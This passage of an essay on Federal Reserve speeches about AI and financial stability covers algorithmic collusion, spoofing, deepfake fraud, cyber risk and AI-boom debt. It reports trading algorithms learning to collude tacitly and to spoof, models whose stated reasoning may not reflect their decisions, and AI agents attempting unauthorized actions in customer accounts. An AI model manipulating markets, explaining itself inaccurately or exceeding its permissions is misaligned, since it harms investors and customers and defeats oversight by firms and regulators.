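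V(s) = max over x of { E[u | s, x] + ρ E[V(s′) | s, x] }

Here s is the current situation, x is the order, u is the profit from the order, s′ is the next situation, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. The value of a situation is the most that an order can be expected to earn now and later. The formula has no term for the other speculators, and the only history the algorithms had was the previous period's price and asset value.

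When there was little random trading and prices did not track value closely, the algorithms learned a price-trigger strategy. They all traded with restraint as long as the price stayed near the level that joint restraint would produce. A large departure from that level triggered aggressive trading, which reduced profits for all of them. The threat of those losses discouraged defection.

An invented example with two traders shows when such a threat works. If both hold back, each earns 5 a round. If both compete, each earns 3. If only one competes, that trader earns 8 that round, and the other then competes forever as punishment. The defector gains 3 once and loses 2 in every later round. If d is the value of the next round relative to the present one, holding back forever is worth 5/(1 − d) and defecting is worth 8 + 3d/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good when d is 0.6 or more. When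 d is 0.5, holding back is worth 10 and defecting 11. When d is 0.8, holding back is worth 25 and defecting 20.

The example assumes each trader can see what the other did. In the simulated market, traders have to infer this from the price, which random orders also move. Dou and colleagues proved that fully rational traders cannot use this threat to sustain collusion if random trading is heavy or prices are already efficient.

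The algorithms earned more than competitive profits under those conditions too, because of what the paper calls "artificial stupidity". Aggressive orders have volatile results when noise is high. If an aggressive order happens to lose badly, the algorithm may stop using it, and then no later results can correct for the bad luck. If the order happens to do well, the algorithm keeps using it, so the lucky result averages out or a later loss cancels it. Over time the algorithms drop aggressive orders and settle on cautious ones, so all the speculators hold back without any threat.

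Both the price-trigger strategy and the learning bias make the market less liquid (harder to trade in without moving the price) and prices less informative. When there is less random trading, the price-trigger strategy becomes more effective, but the learning bias shrinks. A regulator who looked for signs of punishment after a price move could miss the learning bias, which involves no punishment.

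Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion" for behavior that involves no agreement or intent. The objection has some merit for the learning bias, where each algorithm learns poorly from noisy results. Other investors are still harmed, because they trade at worse prices whatever the cause is called. But the distinction matters for enforcement, since antitrust cases have traditionally relied on an agreement or communication.

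### Whether traders would use similar algorithms

In the simulations, all the speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings. Laura Veldkamp, who discussed the paper at a conference in July 2024, mainly criticized this assumption. In Cook's summary of this view, collusion depends on traders using very similar algorithms, but they have strong incentives to differ because not colluding can be highly profitable when others collude. In the invented example, a trader who finds a different algorithm can earn 8 while the rest hold back and earn 5. On this view, tacit collusion by algorithms is very unlikely in real markets.

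Dou and colleagues call identical algorithms "instrumental, though not necessary". They give two reasons to expect traders' algorithms to be similar. First, trading firms often build on similar underlying models, just as online retailers sometimes buy pricing software from the same supplier. Second, if one speculator adopted a better algorithm, the others would upgrade too, until nobody earned much, so they might all prefer to keep a basic one.

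The second reason is weaker than the first. It shifts the collusion from the choice of orders to the choice of algorithm, and it works only if rivals notice an upgrade and match it quickly. Trading firms keep their methods secret, and a firm may accept a later arms race in exchange for a few months of extra profit. A shared supplier does not require firms to hold back from upgrading. Neither argument shows how similar the algorithms in use are, which researchers would need to know to settle the dispute.

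Cook raised collusion as a risk of generative AI, but Dou and colleagues tested Q-learning, which is much simpler and learns only from its own profits. Hansen and Lee tested language models, but for herding rather than collusion, so the two sets of results cannot be combined to draw a conclusion about generative AI.

### Spoofing and models that nobody can audit

Spoofing means placing orders without intending to execute them, to create a false impression of demand. Someone who wants to sell shares might first post large orders to buy them. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their bids, and the spoofer sells at the higher price and cancels the buy orders. Cook cited theoretical work by Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and Gabriel García-Arenas (2025), who showed that self-learning algorithms rewarded only for profit can discover spoofing without their programmers intending it. If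 an algorithm posts and cancels orders while experimenting, and the price moves in its favor, it will learn to repeat the tactic.

This creates a legal problem because US rules on spoofing depend on an intent to cancel the order. A human spoofer may leave messages that reveal a plan, but a firm whose algorithm learned to spoof may have had no plan, and perhaps no employee knew. Cook worried that AI systems could make more complex trades and hide manipulation better than dishonest people do. She linked this to the "black box" problem, where experts cannot explain a complex model's results. If no one can fully audit an algorithm's trades, exchanges and regulators will find it harder to police them.

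Cook also saw reasons for optimism. Large trading platforms are adopting machine learning to detect manipulation and collusion, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), a major derivatives exchange, had reminded its members that they must be able to fully explain and reproduce any decision their algorithms make on its market. She thought this requirement might limit the use of generative AI to execute trades directly.

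A language model's decision is easier to reproduce than to explain. Although the model's answers vary, a firm that saves the exact model, its inputs and its random settings may be able to reproduce a decision. The firm could ask the model to explain the decision, but Hansen and Lee caution that a model's stated reasoning may not be what produced it. The firm could also have a language model devise the strategy and leave the orders to a conventional algorithm, which would be easy to explain line by line. But even a full explanation of each order would not necessarily expose tacit collusion, since a cautious order looks harmless by itself.

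### Whether AI concentrates trading

Cook reported a growing debate over whether AI will concentrate trading among fewer firms. She mentioned one firm that uses 25,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and is building infrastructure worth a billion dollars. Few rivals can match that spending, but generative AI may give small firms access to analysis that only large institutions could previously afford.

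Both could happen in different parts of the market. A small fund can rent a language model to read company reports, but the model won't help it much against a firm that trades in microseconds with its own data center. Cook gave no figures on market shares, so her evidence shows that the barrier is high in one kind of trading but shows little about the rest.

In Dou and colleagues' theoretical model, price-trigger collusion becomes easier as the number of informed speculators falls. Wider access to AI would therefore make this kind of collusion harder. But if the new entrants all rent models from the same few suppliers, trading could become more correlated even as it becomes less concentrated.

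### Cook's return to the subject in 2026

In a May 2026 speech at Stanford, *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, Cook (2026) again listed correlated trading, collusion, manipulation and concentration as possible risks of AI-driven trading. She covered them in one sentence and left out the dispute over whether real algorithms are similar enough to collude. She also repeated the finding that AI agents make more rational decisions than people and might therefore cause fewer bubbles, but did not mention that the same models herded in nearly half their decisions when Hansen and Lee told them herding would be profitable.

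Cook also reported that staff from the Board and all 12 Reserve Banks had spent a short project building AI agent systems to analyze financial stability. Some were more systematic than the Fed's standard methods at finding risks that spread through networks of firms. In the most promising designs, several agents confer before they reach a consensus, and the system forces them to consider contrarian views. That precaution seems wise because some models readily follow a majority.

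## What cases, surveys and market data show about fraud, cyber risk and the AI boom

The trading research came from laboratories and simulated markets, but on fraud the governors could cite actual losses. In an April 2025 speech, *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, Barr (2025) described how criminals use generative AI to pose as someone their victim trusts.

### How deepfake fraud works

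A criminal can imitate a voice by giving a generative model a short recording of the person speaking. The model can then produce new speech with the same tone, inflection and habits of phrasing. For video, Barr described generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces fake images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training the models against each other improves both, which makes the fakes harder to detect. Criminals can also use AI to collect personal details that help an impostor pass identity checks.

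In 2024 the British engineering firm Arup reportedly lost $25 million after an employee joined a video meeting with what looked like the chief financial officer and then transferred the money to thieves. At Ferrari, a caller convincingly imitated the chief executive, down to his southern Italian accent. The fraud failed because the executive who took the call asked a personal question only the real chief executive could answer.

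Because two cases can't show how common such attacks are, Barr cited a 2024 survey in which over 10 percent of companies reported deepfake fraud attempts. That figure doesn't distinguish failed attempts from successful frauds like the one against Arup, and it omits attempts that companies didn't notice.

A genuine employee sent the money Arup lost, so even a perfect identity check by the bank would probably not have stopped the transfer.

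### Where the twentyfold increase comes from

Barr said deepfake attacks had increased twentyfold in three years. His footnote leads to a press release from Signicat, which sells identity verification. Treasury Today also published the release as *Fraud attempts with deepfakes have increased by 2137%* (2025). An increase of 2,137 percent means about 22 times the original level.

Deepfakes made up 0.1 percent of the fraud attempts Signicat detected in 2021 and 6.5 percent in 2024, according to Fintech News. These figures cover one vendor's caseload. The share could have grown because criminals made more deepfakes, because Signicat got better at spotting them, or because it took on clients who attract them.

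The published numbers don't fit together either. Going from 0.1 to 6.5 percent is a 65-fold rise, while a 22-fold rise to 6.5 percent would have to start near 0.3 percent, too far from 0.1 to be a rounding error. A Signicat executive gave the same two shares and the same percentage increase in RFID Journal's *AI Fraud Attempts with Deepfakes Spike in Last Three Years*, so the mismatch isn't one reporter's mistake. Either way, deepfakes went from almost nothing to a noticeable part of Signicat's work, but a bank can't use that to estimate how many attacks to expect or how much it might lose.

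Signicat's report also drew on a survey of 1,206 fraud managers at financial institutions in seven European countries. According to the company's newsroom on Mynewsdesk, AI is behind 42.5 percent of detected fraud attempts, and an estimated 29 percent of such attempts succeed. A success rate would be more useful to a bank than a growth rate, but this estimate comes from a company that sells defenses against fraud.

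Barr repeated the twentyfold figure in October 2025, in *Community Banking* (Barr 2025), but was more careful this time and attributed it to "one source". He was less careful about the cost of cyber incidents, presenting a disagreement among estimates as a tenfold increase. In April he had said that estimates ranged from 1 to 10 percent of global GDP. In October he cited the same two publications but said the costs had "grown from 1 percent to 10 percent".

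### Why attackers can afford to fail

Barr's main argument does not depend on these counts. Fraudsters can try many approaches on many people at little cost per attempt, and they need only a few successes. A bank is slower because it has to review and test its defenses before using them, and a single failure can be very expensive.

In a hypothetical example, a gang makes 10,000 fraud attempts at a cost of $1 each. The bank stops 99.98 percent of them, but the two that succeed take $20,000 each from its customers. The gang collects $40,000 and, after spending $10,000, makes a profit of $30,000.

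Now suppose that better checks halve the success rate and that other measures triple the cost of an attempt. The gang spends $30,000, succeeds once, collects $20,000 and loses $10,000. If N is the number of attempts, p the chance of success, G the gain from a success and c the cost of an attempt, then

profit = N(pG − c)

The attack is profitable as long as the average gain per attempt, pG, is greater than the cost, c. Initially, an attempt gained $4 on average and cost $1. Halving the success rate alone, or tripling the cost alone, would still have left the gang with a profit of $10,000. In this example, both changes are needed to make the fraud unprofitable, and Barr proposed measures of both kinds.

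Most of Barr's proposals would make fraud less likely to succeed. Banks could add voice analysis, facial recognition and behavioral biometrics (which recognize customers by how they act) to their existing identity checks. They could also use software to check a recording's metadata for signs of AI. Barr pointed out that a bank can examine the recipient of a payment as well as the sender, and hold a large or unusual transfer for review. That check might have helped Arup. Customers can confirm a strange request through a separate channel, even when the person making it seems genuine. These measures add some inconvenience, and Barr noted that the most lucrative targets may be the customers least willing to accept it.

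To raise attackers' costs, he wanted police forces to cooperate across borders, countries to adopt consistent laws, and courts to impose heavier penalties. He also wanted action against the upstream organizations that profit from fraud. Faster information sharing would help with both, since a trick that worked at one bank would be less likely to work at the next. Freezing criminals' assets would reduce G, the amount they keep.

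Higher costs should deter mass fraud more than attacks on large companies. With $25 million at stake, the same one-in-5,000 chance makes an attempt worth $5,000, so a few extra dollars of cost would hardly matter. Heavier penalties add little to the expected cost if the police rarely catch anyone. Barr also worried that deepfake technology would become cheaper and more widely available, which would lower c again.

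### What the Treasury's results show about AI against fraud

In November 2024 Bowman used fraud to illustrate what customers could lose if regulators were too cautious about AI. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, received over 15,000 reports of check fraud between February and August 2023, involving more than $688 million in transactions. Bowman called the regulatory response slow, poorly coordinated and generally ineffective.

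She cited the Treasury's results as evidence that AI could help. The Treasury prevented or recovered over $4 billion in fraud in fiscal year 2024, including $1 billion by using machine learning to identify fraud in Treasury checks.

The $688 million combines actual and attempted fraud, so banks and customers lost less than that. The reports concerned checks linked to mail theft, an old crime that doesn't require deepfakes, and the total doesn't show how much AI could do to reduce it. The $4 billion covers several detection processes, and only the $1 billion is clearly a result of machine learning. Bowman didn't estimate how much the Treasury would have recovered with its older methods.

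The Treasury also has an advantage over most banks because it issues its own checks and can compare a suspicious one with its records. A bank often sees a customer's check for the first time when someone tries to cash it. Bowman acknowledged that the Treasury and banks might face different kinds of fraud.

Machine learning has a longer record in payments. In *Technological advancements in payments*, Waller (2025) said that payment firms had used it to detect fraud and money laundering since the early 1990s. Firms are unlikely to have kept paying for it for thirty years if it didn't work, but check fraud grew while it was available. Waller's example was Visa, which is a card network and not a bank, so this record is weak evidence on whether bank rules hold the technology back.

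Cost is another obstacle. In October 2025 Barr said that automated fraud detection had not been worth the price for some community banks, which lack the scale of larger banks. He thought growing AI capacity and more suppliers might lower the price.

### Mythos and the largest banks

In the April 2026 speech in which she defended SR 26-2, Bowman discussed Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that finds weaknesses in software. Banks can use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems, but criminals can also use it to find flaws to exploit. Earlier that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had called the largest banks together to discuss what the model meant for their security.

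Banks of all sizes had told regulators they were concerned about access to Mythos. Their concern was reasonable, because a bank without the model could face attackers who had it or something similar. But access would not remove the asymmetry Barr described, because an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while a bank has to fix all the serious ones and test each repair before installing it on a system that moves customers' money. A tool that finds flaws faster for everyone may therefore favor attackers until banks can also make repairs faster.

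For small banks, their suppliers' access may matter more than their own. Many small banks run on software from the same few core providers, so a provider that found and repaired flaws in its software could protect all its clients. But the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* warned that an attack on a critical supplier could affect several institutions at once, especially if they had few alternatives.

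Bowman promised closer coordination within government, regular communication with banks and frequent reviews of the supervisory approach, but she announced no new requirements. She based her concern on what the model could do and did not report that anyone had used it to attack a bank.

By November the governors were worried about AI agents as well as criminals imitating customers. Barr warned in Milan that banks may be unable to confirm whether an agent operating in a retail account has the customer's permission, Reuters reported. Large banks had already seen agents attempt unauthorized actions in such accounts, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. Barr wanted banks to get customers' consent for specific actions and to use technical controls to limit what an agent can do. The voice and face checks he recommended in 2025 would not help much, because even a legitimate agent has no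 face or voice to check.

### Jefferson's comparison with the dot-com boom

The governors could also use market data to judge whether investors had become too enthusiastic about AI. In November 2025, Jefferson (2025) argued in *AI, the Economy, and Financial Stability* that a repeat of the dot-com boom was unlikely. He acknowledged that AI-related shares had risen almost as fast since 2022 as dot-com shares did between 1996 and 1999, when they gained more than 200 percent, but he saw differences between the companies behind the two booms.

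| | Dot-com firms, late 1990s | AI firms, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | Little or none at many firms | Generally established and growing |
| Price-to-earnings ratio | Very high at the peak | Well below that peak |
| Listed firms | More than 1,000 | About 50, by one measure |
| Use of debt | Mostly limited | Mostly limited, but possibly rising |

His best evidence is the difference in earnings. A profitable company can survive disappointing its investors, while many dot-com firms needed investors to keep funding their losses.

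The price-to-earnings ratio, a company's share price divided by its yearly earnings per share, is less reassuring than it looks. Jefferson compared AI firms in the middle of a boom with dot-com firms at their peak, and a bubble that was still growing could also have lower ratios than the dot-com peak. The ratio is also reassuring only if earnings last. Chipmakers earn much of their money from other companies' spending on AI, so a cut in that spending would reduce their earnings and probably their share prices.

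The two counts of firms are not really comparable. Jefferson identified dot-com firms by industry codes, but took the figure of about 50 from a single exchange-traded fund, the iShares Future AI & Tech ETF. The fund holds only selected companies, so its holdings can't show how far enthusiasm has spread. Researchers found that in the 1990s a company could raise its share price just by adding "dot-com" to its name. Similar excitement today might appear in private funding rounds instead, and Jefferson acknowledged that private markets could hide some of it.

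A year later, the evidence on earnings still supported his view, at least for the market as a whole. In *美联储重磅报告*, a summary of the Federal Reserve's November 2026 Financial Stability Report, 樊 (2026) noted that the ratio of share prices to expected earnings had fallen over the year because expected earnings had risen. The ratio was still high by historical standards.

### What the Fed's market contacts feared

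Jefferson also cited a survey for the November 2025 Financial Stability Report, which the Federal Reserve publishes twice a year. Thirty percent of the survey's contacts named a turn in sentiment toward AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 9 percent in the spring.

The New York Fed's staff surveyed only 23 people, so 30 percent is seven people and 9 percent is about two. The staff chose market professionals rather than a random sample, and respondents could name a risk without thinking it likely. Jefferson declined to judge how likely such a turn was.

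The share nevertheless kept rising. In May 2026 it was 50 percent, and the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report Overview* (2026) listed AI among the main risks, along with an oil shock, private credit and persistent inflation. In November it reached 87 percent, or 20 of 23 contacts.

Some of this increase may come from a change in what people meant by AI risk. In 2025 Jefferson described a fear that investors would lose their enthusiasm. According to 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查*, the contacts who named AI in November 2026 were also worried about cyberattacks and complicated financing. In the same survey, 52 percent named a broad fall in risky assets as a separate risk, and 43 percent named cyberattacks as one.

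Randall (2026) reported in August, in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, that the FSB, the US brokerage regulator FINRA and Canada's bank supervisor had also flagged AI as a threat to financial stability. They cited high valuations, borrowing by small investors and weak cybersecurity.

### The borrowing since Jefferson spoke

Jefferson's reassurance about debt became outdated soonest. He had said that AI firms' limited borrowing might reduce the damage a change in market sentiment could do through credit markets. But he had also pointed to large bond sales a few weeks earlier and warned that losses could grow if AI firms borrowed more.

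*The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt that year to pay for advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31 percent of investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6 percent. According to *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026), the $680 billion leaves out some private placements, so the full amount is higher.

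The November 2026 report also examined promises that do not appear on balance sheets as debt. Seven large technology companies had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started. They had made more than $2 trillion of other commitments, including take-or-pay contracts, which require a customer to pay for capacity even if it goes unused. Some had guaranteed the future value of equipment and would have to make up the difference if the equipment sold for less.

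Suppose, in another invented example, that a developer borrows $1 billion to build a data center that a technology company has agreed to rent for 15 years. The developer owes the debt, but the lender is counting on the technology company's rent to repay it. If demand for AI disappoints, the technology company still has to pay for a building it doesn't need, and if it can't pay, the lender may lose money too.

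The Federal Reserve cautioned that these commitments are not directly comparable with debt. Its total of more than $3 trillion adds up payments due over many years without discounting later ones to present value, and companies would receive something in return for much of the money. Barr called the total a "potential maximum nominal value" and expected the same seven companies' ordinary debt to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year.

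Some of the financing is also circular, because chip designers and large cloud companies invest in smaller AI firms, which use that support to borrow and buy chips. In a downturn, the large companies might absorb the losses and protect everyone else, but they could also lose far more than their balance sheets suggest. Jefferson's point about earnings matters more now that lenders depend on them, but it is also less certain because some of those earnings depend on the financing.

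By then, the Federal Reserve was comparing the AI boom to telecommunications networks rather than dot-com shares. 樊 reported that AI investment could soon outpace the telecom boom of the late 1990s, though the cloud companies' strong cash flow had limited their need to borrow until 2026. Bowman, too, warned on November 10 that disappointing returns could cause a large fall in share prices, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). Barr's incremental scenario had included such a fall, which would hurt lenders as well as shareholders with this much borrowing.

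Lichtenberg reported that the largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-center developers, private credit vehicles and utilities. That figure includes borrowers with many other sources of income, and banks still hold capital near record levels, so it is not a forecast of losses. Life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lenders hold the riskier debt. Barr worried that investors would sell more heavily in a panic because they could not tell who stood to lose. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, said in November that its staff had started to model what would happen if AI disappointed, as well as if it set off a boom.
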